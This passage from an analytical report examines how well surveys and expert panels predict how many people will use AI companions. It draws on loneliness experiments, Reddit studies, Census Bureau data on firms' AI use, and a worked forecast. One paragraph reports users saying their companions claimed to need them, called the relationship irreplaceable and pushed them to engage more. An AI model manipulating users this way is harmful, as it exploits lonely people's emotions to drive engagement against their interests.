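Glasman and Albarracín also found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when they stayed the same over time. Views of a chatbot may change in the first few weeks. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions chatted with an unfamiliar generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. Non-users' views might develop differently. Still, if even experienced users change their view of a chatbot after a few conversations,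 a non-user's opinion before the first one is probably not very stable.

### Expecting too little

There is some evidence that people expect less from AI companions than they get. It comes mainly from experiments on loneliness by the marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues.

One experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with an AI that researchers presented as a person. Participants predicted beforehand whether the activity would make them feel more or less lonely and connected, then reported afterwards how they felt. The table combines the two feelings into a score out of 100, with higher scores meaning lonelier and less connected.

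| Activity | People | Expected | Actual | Overestimate of loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 54 | 43.6 | 34.5 | 9.1 |
| AI chatbot that people took for a person | 32 | 37.7 | 25.6 | 12.1 |
| Another person | 46 | 36.3 | 32.9 | 3.4 |
| YouTube | 37 | 45.1 | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| Nothing | 58 | 61.2 | 63.7 | −2.5 |

People who chatted with the AI felt less lonely than they had expected, but so did people who used YouTube, by almost the same amount. Most participants presumably knew YouTube well. Unfamiliarity with AI companions is therefore not needed to explain the error, and people may simply underestimate how much a pleasant quarter of an hour will help. (The experiment did suggest that the AI was more effective. On a separate loneliness scale, scores fell clearly after chatting with it, but not after YouTube.)

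De Freitas and colleagues ran this experiment in April 2023 with an early model from the GPT-3 family. A year later they ran a longer one, using GPT-4 with a memory of past conversations. They asked 246 people to imagine chatting with the AI for 15 minutes a day for a week, and compared their predictions with the experience of 314 others who did it. The first group predicted that each chat would reduce loneliness by an average of 4.4 points out of 100. The actual reduction in the second group was 5.9 points.

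That gap is small and may be due to chance. It was statistically clear only in a test that pooled all seven days, treating each person's seven answers as if they came from seven people. There was no clear difference in the researchers' main model, which accounted for repeated answers. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's popularity may have raised people's expectations since the first experiment. If so, people's guesses are becoming more accurate as they get to know chatbots, and forecasters can't assume that the 2023 error still exists.

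People can misjudge what an AI companion would do for them and still correctly predict whether they will use one. Someone who wrongly believes that a companion would do nothing for them may tell a pollster they won't use one, and then not use one because of that belief. Their answer leads the survey to understate uptake only if something corrects the belief before the forecast date, such as a friend's recommendation or a conversation with ChatGPT that turns personal.

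Some people may also resist AI companions for reasons that a good experience wouldn't change. *Why Most Resist AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) reports that people already believed AI companions were more available and less judgmental than human ones, but thought them incapable of realising the underlying values of a relationship. Telling these people that a companion is always there for them would add little to what they believe. They might still use a chatbot for comfort if they didn't think of it as a relationship.

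Others may never have considered using an AI companion. Before their first experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness. The most common answers were social media and YouTube, followed by gaming, films and music. Nobody mentioned an AI companion. People are much more likely to have heard of AI companions now, but a survey answer from someone who has only just heard of them is still a weak basis for a forecast.

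### From assistant to companion

People can also end up with an AI companion without deciding to get one. Someone who uses ChatGPT only to write emails could honestly tell a pollster that they don't plan to use an AI companion, and later start using ChatGPT as one.

The largest collection of such stories comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to classify 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts. About 250 described how the writer had started using an AI companion. In 61% of those, the writer had not been looking for one, and the most common starting point was using AI for a practical task. Of all the classified posts, 37% mentioned ChatGPT, 3% Character.AI and 2% Replika.

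These percentages are rough. When the researchers repeated the classification with a second AI model, the two sets of results agreed only moderately. Replika users also have their own forum, which may be one reason they seldom appear in this one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that people introducing their AI partners repeatedly stress that they never sought one, which presents them as rational people who happened to fall in love. Members who did seek an AI partner might therefore prefer to describe the relationship as unplanned.

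More importantly, the 61% is a share of people who ended up with a companion, so it is weak evidence of how many chatbot users will. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 10 people intend to get an AI companion and 6 of them do. Another 500 use chatbots for practical tasks and have no such intention, but 2% of them (10 people) become companion users anyway. Unplanned users then make up 10 of the 16 companion users, or 63%, even though 98% of the practical users never became companion users. The same forum posts could come from a population in which practical users rarely become companion users or one in which they often do.

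Other studies confirm that the two kinds of use overlap. *Digital Companionship* surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 people. As expected, Replika users were more likely to have a social and emotional relationship with their chatbot. But some people used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. The paper also cites earlier studies in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion. The survey was done at one point in time, so it can't show how many participants began with practical tasks.

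Interviews can show how practical use turns into companionship. *Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people recruited from Reddit forums about AI companions. One had created an AI character to help with a new job in healthcare. They talked every day, the conversation moved on to other subjects, and "at one point," the participant said, "I started calling her a friend". Another began by asking for things like a cookie recipe and came to rely on several chatbots for emotional support. Practical help may also be part of the friendship. *From the 2026 survey* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) quotes a respondent who considers AI a friend because it understands them, advises them and helps them with emails, their résumé and job applications.

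The best evidence that use itself leads to companionship comes from Zhang and colleagues' year-long study of Character.AI users. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial companionship use. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who mentioned companionship when describing the relationship rose from 173 to 217. Part of that rise may have come from fuller answers, since more people also described several kinds of use the second time. The results may not apply to people who use ChatGPT at work.

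Drifting raises the adoption rate among non-intenders, and it can happen only to people who already use chatbots. A survey that asks about current chatbot use would therefore help forecasters identify non-intenders who may become companion users, even if those people can't foresee it themselves.

### Openness in 2024 and use in 2025

If surveys understate uptake, we would expect later use to exceed earlier openness. Two surveys appear to show this, but they differ in almost every respect. In the 2024 survey that Wang and Toscano analysed, the Institute for Family Studies (2024) found that 10% of Americans under 40 were open to having an AI friend and 1% already had one. About 13 months later, 25% of Americans under 30 told AP-NORC that they had used AI for companionship.

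| | Institute for Family Studies | AP-NORC |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | May 20–June 7, 2024 | July 10–14, 2025 |
| Ages | 18–39 | 18–29 |
| Sample | 2,000 people, opt-in panel | The under-30s among 1,437 adults, probability panel |
| Subject | "Having an AI friend" (a robot or virtual entity) | Using AI for "companionship", one of eight uses on a list |
| Type of question | How people feel about it | How often they do it |
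| Answers counted here | Open to it, or already has an AI friend | Anything except "never" |
| Result | 11% | 25% |

Several of these differences would make the second figure higher even if nobody had changed their mind. People under 30 use chatbots for companionship more than people in their thirties do. A single conversation counts as use, whereas having a friend suggests something lasting. Careless answers probably inflate AP-NORC's figure too. Some of the people who reported use may already have started before the 2024 survey. The 25% also has a margin of error of around 7 points if about a fifth of AP-NORC's respondents were under 30.

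In 2024, 1% of respondents said they already had an AI friend. The gap between that figure and the later one for using AI for companionship is much more likely to reflect different questions than about 25-fold growth in use among young adults in 13 months. Real growth probably contributed too.

The comparison also depends on which survey measured use. In Pew's survey of February 2026, 7% of adults under 30 used chatbots for companionship, less than the 11% who had been open to an AI friend in 2024. By that measure, the 2024 survey seems to have overstated uptake. Even if the higher estimate of 25% is right, people who had rejected the idea may not have changed their minds. Another 32% of the 2024 respondents had mixed feelings or weren't sure, so all of the later users could have come from that group and the people who were open to an AI friend.

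A comparison of romantic use has similar problems. In 2024, 7% of adults under 40 who were neither married nor cohabiting were open to an AI romantic partner or already had one. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports on a later survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies. Among those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, about twice the 2024 figure for a mostly single group. The difference may again have more to do with the questions than with people's ability to predict their own behavior, since someone may flirt with a chatbot for fun and still reject the idea of an AI partner.

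Only a survey that questions the same people again can settle whether they can foresee their own use of an AI companion. If the Institute for Family Studies could contact its 2,000 respondents again, it could find out how many in each group have since used one, including the 57% who were against having an AI friend.

### People who stop

People who correctly predict that they will try an AI companion may still wrongly expect to keep using it. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 (25%) had stopped. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that these people had stopped using Character.AI and in another that they no longer used chatbots. If they had only stopped using Character.AI, some might still have had an AI companion, for example on ChatGPT.

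Of the original 1,182 participants, 743 didn't answer the second survey. The true share who stopped using their chatbot would be 9% if none of the 743 had stopped, and 72% if all of them had. But about 704 of them couldn't be reached because they had left Prolific, the paid-survey website where the researchers recruited them, and leaving Prolific is not much evidence that someone stopped using a chatbot. Of the roughly 478 participants still on the site, 439 (92%) answered the second survey.

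Heavy users were less likely than light users to return for the second survey, and among people who returned, heavy users were more likely to have continued. The missing participants may therefore have been less likely to quit, so the 25% could be somewhat too high for the original group.

For people who are new to companions, though, it is probably too low. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters, and half had used it for over a year, so the study excluded anyone who tried it for a weekend and lost interest. If half of new users gave up within a month, and a quarter of the rest gave up over the following year, only about 38% (0.5 × 0.75) would still be using a companion at the end. The first of these rates is invented, and a real one can't be estimated from Zhang and colleagues' study.

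In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, loneliness fell most after the first conversation and by smaller, similar amounts on the other six days. Someone who judged a companion by the first day might therefore expect a little too much from the rest of the week. Of the people who had to chat every day, 23% dropped out, compared with 14% of those who only had to rate their loneliness, although both groups stood to earn a $15 bonus for finishing. Daily chats took far more time than the ratings, and missing one day meant leaving the study, so the difference is only weak evidence that people tire of companions.

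Research on home robots suggests that the qualities that attract people to a product may differ from those that keep them using it. In a 2017 study, Maartje de Graaf and colleagues placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and asked why some people refused or stopped using them. They concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, but must serve a practical purpose to keep them. Chatbots are easier to keep using than a robot that needs space and maintenance, and ChatGPT has many practical uses. A companion app that offers only conversation may lose users as the robots did.

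Some people stop using a companion, or use it less, when they no longer need it as much. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees had used a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted it after realising that they could manage alone. Another said they would stop using Anthropic's chatbot Claude once a stressful period had passed. A third still used a companion after getting married, but less often. People might foresee such changes if a pollster asked, but they would first have to foresee the loneliness or stress that made them start.

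Few current users seem to expect to stop. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' data, about 85% of the posts that mentioned the writer's future use expressed a plan to continue, and about 2% expressed a plan to cut down or quit. The 2% is hard to compare with the 25% who stopped using Character.AI, because people who write popular posts about their AI partners are probably among the most committed users, and those who lose interest have little reason to announce it on the forum.

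Users also can't foresee what companies will do. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many members of the forum wrote that their companion had become a stranger, and some described grief. A person who sincerely planned to keep the same companion for years could have lost it that week. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after complaints, which nobody could have confidently predicted either.

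Other influences keep people using companions longer than they might expect. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults described gradually chatting with their AI partners more often and for longer. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said their companions claimed to need them, presented the relationship as irreplaceable and kept pushing them to engage more. People who have never used a companion are unlikely to allow for this pressure when they estimate how long they would keep using one.

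### Trying and keeping

Most of the evidence that people underestimate their future use of an AI companion is about starting, while most of the evidence that they overestimate it is about continuing. People may not foresee starting because they expect too little benefit, or because they drift into companionship from practical use. Respondents to the same survey could therefore underestimate their chance of starting and overestimate how long they would continue.

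Suppose 10% of people say they expect to be using an AI companion a year from now. During that year 25% try one, and 30% of them are still using it at the end. The survey figure is then far below the share who tried a companion (25%) but above the share still using one (7.5%). If 60% of those who tried a companion had kept using it, the share still using one would be 15%, and the survey figure would have been too low on both measures. In this example, the survey overstates continued use only if fewer than 40% of people who try a companion are still using it at the end of the year.

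Existing polls give a rough idea of whether 40% is high or low. In Verasight's survey, 23% of the people who had ever used a companion app were frequent users. In AP-NORC's survey, 56% of those who used AI for companionship did so at least several times a week. In the *Secret Soulmates* survey, 15% used a romantic companion regularly and another 20% to 30% had experimented with one, so regular users were between a third and 43% of everyone who had tried one. These shares fall on both sides of 40%. They aren't true continuation rates, because some people had only just started and others had never wanted more than occasional use.

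Many more people try a companion than become attached to one. According to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, research by Walter Pasquarelli found that nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 in the US and UK had used chatbots for companionship. Yet fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. So someone who tells a pollster that they could never bond with a chatbot may well be right and still use one for company.

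A single question about future use can't show whether people misjudge their chance of trying an AI companion or their chance of continuing to use one. A pollster could instead ask people for the probability that they will talk to an AI for company or emotional support at least once in the next year, and the probability that they will be doing so several times a week at the end of that year. If people tend to underestimate the first and overestimate the second, a follow-up survey would show it, and a forecaster could then adjust the first answer upward and the second downward.

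## AI adoption plans and forecasts checked against outcomes

Nobody seems to have checked people's expectations about AI companions against their later use, but a similar check is possible for businesses. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked firms every two weeks whether they use AI and whether they expect to be using it in the next six months. A forecaster can compare the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later.

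### What firms expected and what they did

The questions are part of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers about 1.2 million firms, split into six groups that each receive a questionnaire every 12 weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) gives the original wording. One question asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks, and the other asked whether the respondent thought it would do so in the next six months. The second question measures a behavioural expectation and specifies a period, which polls about AI companions rarely do.

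| When firms answered | Expected to use AI within six months | Reported using it about six months later | Reported share ÷ expected share | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6.3% | 5.4% (February 2024) | 0.86 | Producing goods or services |
| February 2024 | 6.6% | about 5.7% (autumn 2024) | 0.86 | Producing goods or services |
| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% (end of June 2025) | about 1.0 | Producing goods or services |
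| Autumn 2025 | about 14% | no figure with the same wording | – | Producing goods or services |
| End of 2025 | about 21% | just over 21% (second quarter of 2026) | about 1.0 | Any business function |

The first two expected shares come from Bonney and colleagues. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that use was in line with those plans by the end of June. The 5.7% for autumn 2024 is calculated from the Federal Reserve's figures, which show that use grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, over the following year. The last two expected shares come from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), and the final outcome comes from TechInformed, a technology news site.

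In the first two comparisons, actual use was about a seventh lower than firms had expected. In the last two, firms were about right. Highfill and Samuels found the same pattern across the whole period in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, with a short spell in between when AI spread faster than firms had expected. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the paper, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, adds that firms' expectations were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, but that accuracy varied greatly between industries. A 2-point error is proportionally much larger when 5% of firms use AI than when 20% do.

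Highfill and Samuels call this a learning curve. Firms may have become better at judging what AI could do for them, or they may have been equally optimistic throughout while AI products improved enough to meet their expectations. A few years of data can't distinguish these explanations, and the second gives no reason to expect forecasts to stay accurate.

To be useful, firms' expectations also have to be more accurate than a forecast of no change. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms used AI, so a forecast of no change would have missed the February figure by 1.7 points, while firms' expectations missed it by 0.9. In the next period, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate, missing by about 0.3 points while expectations missed by 0.9. At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms used AI, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 3 points, while expectations were almost exactly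 right.

The expectations were most useful when the trend changed. According to Nathan Goldschlag, a co-author of the Census Bureau's 2024 paper, the share of firms expecting to use AI began to rise in August 2024, while actual use kept to its earlier trend. Use began to grow faster about six months later. Extrapolating from past use would have missed the change. If a survey asked people every month whether they expected to use an AI companion within a set period, it might give a similar early warning, even if the answers overstated or understated actual use.

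### What the totals hide

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) describes expected use as use "at any point" in the next six months, while the question about current use covers only two weeks. If 5 of 100 firms used AI all the time and 2 used it in one two-week period out of four, all 7 would be right to expect some use, but on average only 5.5 would report it in a given survey. The ratio of reported to expected use would be 0.79 even though every firm had predicted its own use correctly. The early ratios of 0.86 are therefore not proof that firms were too optimistic, and the later ratios of 1.0 may mean that more firms took up AI than had expected to.

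The same problem would arise if a pollster asked people whether they would talk to an AI companion at some point this year, then compared the answers with the share who had done so in the past week.

Accurate totals also don't show how many firms carried out their plans. In February 2024, 6.6% of firms expected to use AI, and about 5.7% used it in the autumn. That could happen if 70% of the firms that expected to use AI did so, along with 1.2% of the rest, or if those rates were 50% and 2.6%. The Census Bureau could calculate both rates by matching each firm's answers over time, because firms that answer every questionnaire answer again after 24 weeks, or nearly six months, though the rates would cover only businesses.

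In Bonney and colleagues' data, 52% of the firms that expected to use AI were already using it, and only 2.8% of all firms were non-users planning to start. Among existing users, 14.5% expected to stop and another 17.6% didn't know whether they would continue. Someone forecasting uptake of AI companions would also need to look at new users separately from existing ones.

Nearly 23% of firms didn't know whether they would be using AI in six months. Bonney and colleagues kept these firms in the total for their main results, which gave 5.4% current use and 6.6% expected use in February 2024, an expected growth of 22% over six months. When they left out the "don't know" answers to each question, the figures were 6.0% and 8.6%, an expected growth of 43%. Polls about companions also have a sizeable "not sure" group, and dropping it could change a forecast just as much.

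### The change of wording

On November 17, 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions" instead of "in producing goods or services" (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). A firm that used AI only to write advertisements or sort invoices could now answer yes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that measured use jumped from about 10% to 17% and attributes the jump to the new wording.

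The ratio of reported to expected AI use is close to 1 when the question wording stays the same, but comparing answers across the wording change makes firms look far too cautious. Under the old wording, about 14% of firms in autumn 2025 expected to be using AI within six months. Under the new wording, 19.8% reported using it by May 3, 2026, which gives a ratio of 1.4.

Even an unemotional definition like "producing goods or services" made this much difference. A pollster who changed "companionship" to "companionship or emotional support" between two surveys might produce a jump of similar size.

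Low response rates are another reason for caution about the later figures. About 16% of firms responded to the survey's first AI supplement and about 10% to the second, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The Census Bureau weights the answers to correct for differences in response, but weighting can't fully correct the results if firms interested in AI are more willing to answer questions about it.

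### From firms to people

Comparable checks on individuals are hard to find. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which is included in the Federal Reserve's data, the share of US adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36% in August 2024 to 50% in November 2025. These figures cover use but not plans, so they can't show whether people who intended to start did so. They also don't separate companionship from other uses, such as recipes and homework.

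Firms' AI plans are a poor basis for estimating how often people who intend to use AI companions will do so. A company may have a budget, a supplier and a manager assigned to introduce AI, while a person can tell ChatGPT about a bad day without any planning. People may also be embarrassed to report using a companion, which is not a concern with a business use such as sorting invoices. However, individuals know what they did last week, whereas someone answering for a firm may not know its plans. When the Census Bureau tested its questions, some respondents worked in accounting and didn't know about their company's technical plans.

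The data show that expectations can be useful even for a new technology that few respondents use. Only 4% to 6% of firms used AI at the start, close to the 4% of adults who Pew found used it for companionship. The survey of firms had a fixed period, a direct question about expected use and repeated measurements with the same wording. A pollster could copy all three for AI companions.

Some firms use AI without recognising it, just as some people don't recognise their AI use as companionship. Bonney and colleagues point out that these firms rely on AI built into other companies' products, so they may say in good faith that they don't use AI.

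### Asking forecasters about everyone

A researcher can ask forecasters what the whole population will do instead of asking people what they will do themselves. A good forecaster can allow for people who don't intend to use a companion, changes in technology, and survey respondents' tendency to misjudge their own behaviour.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, has done this for AI companions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, who answer about six forecasting questions a month. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. It pays participants, offers prizes for accuracy and asks them to explain their answers.

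In the third round, panelists forecast the share of US adults who will report using AI for companionship at least once a day. They saw a baseline of 6% from AP-NORC's July 2025 poll.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert's forecast | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Middle half of experts' forecasts | 8–15% | 11–25% | 16–40% |
| Median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles | 7% and 15% | 10% and 25% | 15% and 45% |

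The second row shows how much experts disagreed, and the third how unsure a typical expert was. For 2030, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the figure would be 10% or less and the same chance that it would be 25% or more. Superforecasters' predictions were similar to the experts'. The median member of the public predicted 20% for 2040, well below the experts' 30%.

Even the public's 20% is higher than the share of Americans who tell YouGov they have formed, or could form, a deep emotional bond with a chatbot, though daily company doesn't require such a bond. A researcher could test whether people are also more likely to predict that others will use a companion than that they will themselves by asking the same respondents both questions about the same behaviour.

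Panelists who expected high use mentioned widespread loneliness, more capable AI and the spread of assistants into phones, cars and glasses. Such devices could keep people company in brief exchanges throughout the day, even if they weren't looking for it. Others expected little regulation and thought stigma would fade. Those who expected low use argued that AI can't replace human contact, that the novelty will wear off, or that suicides linked to AI companions will reduce trust and bring tighter rules.

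Some of the more specific arguments are weak. One panelist based the size of the market on the share of US adults who go to therapy, which they claimed was about a quarter. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this figure comes from a survey in which 23% had received counselling or medication for their mental health in the past year. That is a broader group than people in therapy, and many people use companions for fun or company rather than therapy. Another panelist compared companions to Facebook, which about half of US adults used daily in 2021. But companions, unlike Facebook, don't become more useful to people as their friends join.

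Several panelists saw young people's habits as a preview of everyone's. AP-NORC found that 25% of adults under 30 had used AI for companionship, including occasional use. Among all adults in the poll, about three in eight users used it daily. If that proportion held for adults under 30, about 9% of them would be daily users. Daily use would then reach only 9% in 2040 even if every adult behaved as young adults did in 2025. To reach 30%, use would also have to grow a great deal within each generation.

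### How the choice of poll could decide the result

The experts expect daily use to grow from 6% to 15% by 2030. Under the institute's rules for settling the question, the measured figure could change by that much even if people's behaviour stayed the same.

AP-NORC's baseline question asked only about "companionship" and left respondents to decide what it meant. The rules accept nationally representative polls that ask about daily use for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". In Pew's survey, emotional support or advice was 2.5 times as common a use of chatbots as companionship. If AP-NORC's respondents took companionship in the narrow sense, a poll with the broader wording could produce the whole of the forecast growth by itself. (If they already counted emotional support as companionship, the change would be smaller.)

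Comparing Pew's 4% for companionship with Elon University's 27% for companion use gives a similar result. Neither figure measures daily use, but AP-NORC found three daily users for every eight users. Applying that ratio gives daily use of roughly 1.5% for Pew and 10% for Elon. The gap of nearly 9 points is about as large as the growth forecast for 2030, and by Elon's definition, daily use would already match the experts' median forecast for the end of 2027. The proportion of users who are daily users probably differs between the two definitions, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of definition matters.

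If several polls qualify, the institute will use "the most recent, reliable measure", which leaves some room for judgement. If none qualifies, it will survey at least 1,000 adults through an online platform such as CloudResearch or Prolific, keeping as close as possible to earlier wording. With 1,000 respondents, a result of 15% would have a margin of error of about 2 points, not counting any bias from the opt-in panel.

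The forecasts also depend on the baseline. For another question, about the share of work hours in which people use generative AI, the institute showed panelists a baseline of 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' median forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the baseline they saw, but only about four times the revised one. If later work showed that daily companionship in 2025 was really 3%, it would be unclear whether to keep the experts' forecast of 15% or apply their growth factor of 2.5, which would give 7.5%.

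A forecaster can reduce these problems by naming one poll and one wording in advance, such as "the share who say they use AI for companionship at least daily when AP-NORC repeats its 2025 question." This target is narrower, but the forecaster could check the prediction against a later result.

### The record of AI forecasters

The companion forecast can't be checked before 2028. Forecasts of AI's abilities offer some evidence sooner, and many have been too low. The same expert panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 31% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2025. The result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and three-quarters of the experts had predicted 37.5% or less.

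Epoch AI's article covers a different group of forecasters, who did better. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. They predicted 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues also report that experts and superforecasters surveyed in 2022 significantly underestimated how much AI would progress by 2025.

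In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and similarly found that most had been too low. But these forecasts were mainly about capabilities and revenue, and neither measures how many people confide in a chatbot. A company can double its revenue by selling more to programmers, and a model can get much better at mathematics without becoming a better companion.

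Faster-than-expected improvement in AI therefore doesn't by itself justify raising the companion forecast, because adoption can follow a different course. In late 2023 and early 2024, firms in the business survey took up AI more slowly than they had expected, while forecasters were underestimating what AI could do. Better AI may eventually bring in more companion users, but some people reject the idea for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities.

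Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers to questions about AI's future. On one question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected rapid progress and among those who didn't. The expert panel's range of 10% to 25% for daily companionship in 2030 is meant to have only a 50% chance of containing the result, and the chance is lower if the panel's members are as overconfident as Carlini's readers.

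## Correcting a forecast of AI companion use

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know how many US adults will use an AI companion every day a year later. They have polls on openness and use, and follow-through rates from other products, but they will have to guess many of the other inputs. The calculation below labels each guess as assumed, so readers can substitute their own numbers.

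### Step 1: fix the outcome

The forecaster first writes down what counts as use, which population the forecast covers and what date it is for. In this example, the outcome is the share of US adults who say in December 2027 that they use AI for companionship at least once a day, assuming AP-NORC repeats its July 2025 question then.

Naming the poll matters because AP-NORC's figure for any companionship use (16%) is four times that in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

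The forecast outcome is self-reported use, which careless answers probably inflate. Assuming that 4% of respondents answered at random, true daily use in 2025 was about 4% instead of the reported 6%. This error doesn't make a forecast of the next poll less accurate, provided that about as many people answer carelessly again.

### Step 2: start from measured use

In July 2025, 6% of AP-NORC's respondents used AI for companionship daily, 10% used it less often, 75% never did and 8% didn't know. A single poll can't show a trend, but YouGov has asked almost the same question twice. In YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), 16% of US adult citizens had used AI for companionship, and a year later 14% had.

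The share of people who have ever tried something can hardly fall in a year, so the drop is probably sampling error. Only about 700 people saw the companionship item in 2026, because YouGov showed each respondent a random 15 of 23 tasks. The change between the two polls has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the true share could have risen by at most about 2.4 points. Over the same year, the share who would not consider using AI this way rose from 59% to 69%, although some of that rise may have come from people who had been unsure.

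Meanwhile, Rainie and Anderson report that weekly use of large language models rose from 52% of US adults in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. If the use of AI for companionship had grown in proportion, YouGov's 16% would have become 20%. The simplest forecast is therefore that daily use will still be 6% in December 2027.

### Step 3: apply the uptake equation with ranges

The forecaster next estimates uptake from intentions with the earlier equation, uptake = s × c + (1 − s) × n. Nobody has published a dated intention question about companions, so all three inputs are assumed. The share of intenders (s) is 10%, their follow-through rate (c) is between 20% and 60%, and the adoption rate among non-intenders (n) is between 2% and 15%. The ranges for c and n roughly cover the rates researchers have found for other products and behaviours.

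| Non-intender adoption rate | 20% of intenders follow through | 40% do | 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| 8.5% | 9.7% | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| 15% | 15.5% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

The share who have ever used a companion ranges from 3.8% to 19.5%. It changes by 4 points across a row and by about 12 down a column. A forecaster who only discounts what intenders say therefore corrects the smaller source of uncertainty. Even if no intender followed through, uptake could still range from 1.8% to 13.5%.

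The assumed share of non-users who intend to use an AI companion (s = 10%) is probably too high. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 14% of people had not used AI for companionship but would consider it, and most of them would need a definite plan to use it for s to reach 10%. But cutting s to 5% would only lower the top of the range from 19.5% to 17.3%.

A bigger problem is that most of the table contradicts step 2. AP-NORC found that 16% had already used AI for companionship in 2025, so the share who have ever used it can't be 3.8% in 2027. Used this way, the equation suits a product that nobody has tried yet. For companions, the forecaster should apply it to the other 84% and add the existing users:

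ever used = 16% + 84% × (3.8% to 19.5%) = 19.2% to 32.4%

This assumes that the 16% from July 2025 still holds in December 2026, as YouGov's flat trend suggests. The same trend makes even the bottom of the new range look high. A rise of at most 2.4 points in a year means that no more than about 3% of non-users started, compared with 3.8% under the table's most cautious assumptions.

### Step 4: convert ever used to daily use

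In AP-NORC's poll, 6 of every 16 people who used AI for companionship did so daily, or 37.5%. Multiplying the forecast ranges by this share gives daily use of 1.4% to 7.3% for the survey-only range of 3.8% to 19.5%, and 7.2% to 12.1% for the range that includes existing users.

Even the lowest figure in the second range is above the 6% who used AI for companionship daily in 2025. This is because the number of people who have ever tried a companion can only grow, so a fixed ratio of daily users to people who have tried one makes the forecast of daily use grow too. But some daily users quit and still count as having tried one, so the ratio should tend to fall as a product gets older.

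It could also rise, because people who use AI every day have more occasions to talk to it about themselves. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The size of that jump is doubtful, because Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that roughly a quarter of adults already used chatbots daily in February. The direction is more believable, because the share using AI tools at least daily also rose between YouGov's two polls, from 13% to 21%.

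Other surveys suggest a lower ratio of daily users to all users. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a George Mason University survey of 507 adults in which 53.6% used chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs and about 15% did so daily, so about 28% of users were daily users. In Verasight's survey, 24% of those who had tried a companion app were frequent users, though "frequent" may not mean daily.

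The next table shows how much each input affects the forecast. The starting point is the middle of the assumed ranges (c = 40% and n = 8.5%), which gives daily use of 9.7%. Each row changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Values tried | Daily use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who have already used a companion | 4% (Pew) to 16% (AP-NORC) | 5.7% to 9.7% | 4.0 points |
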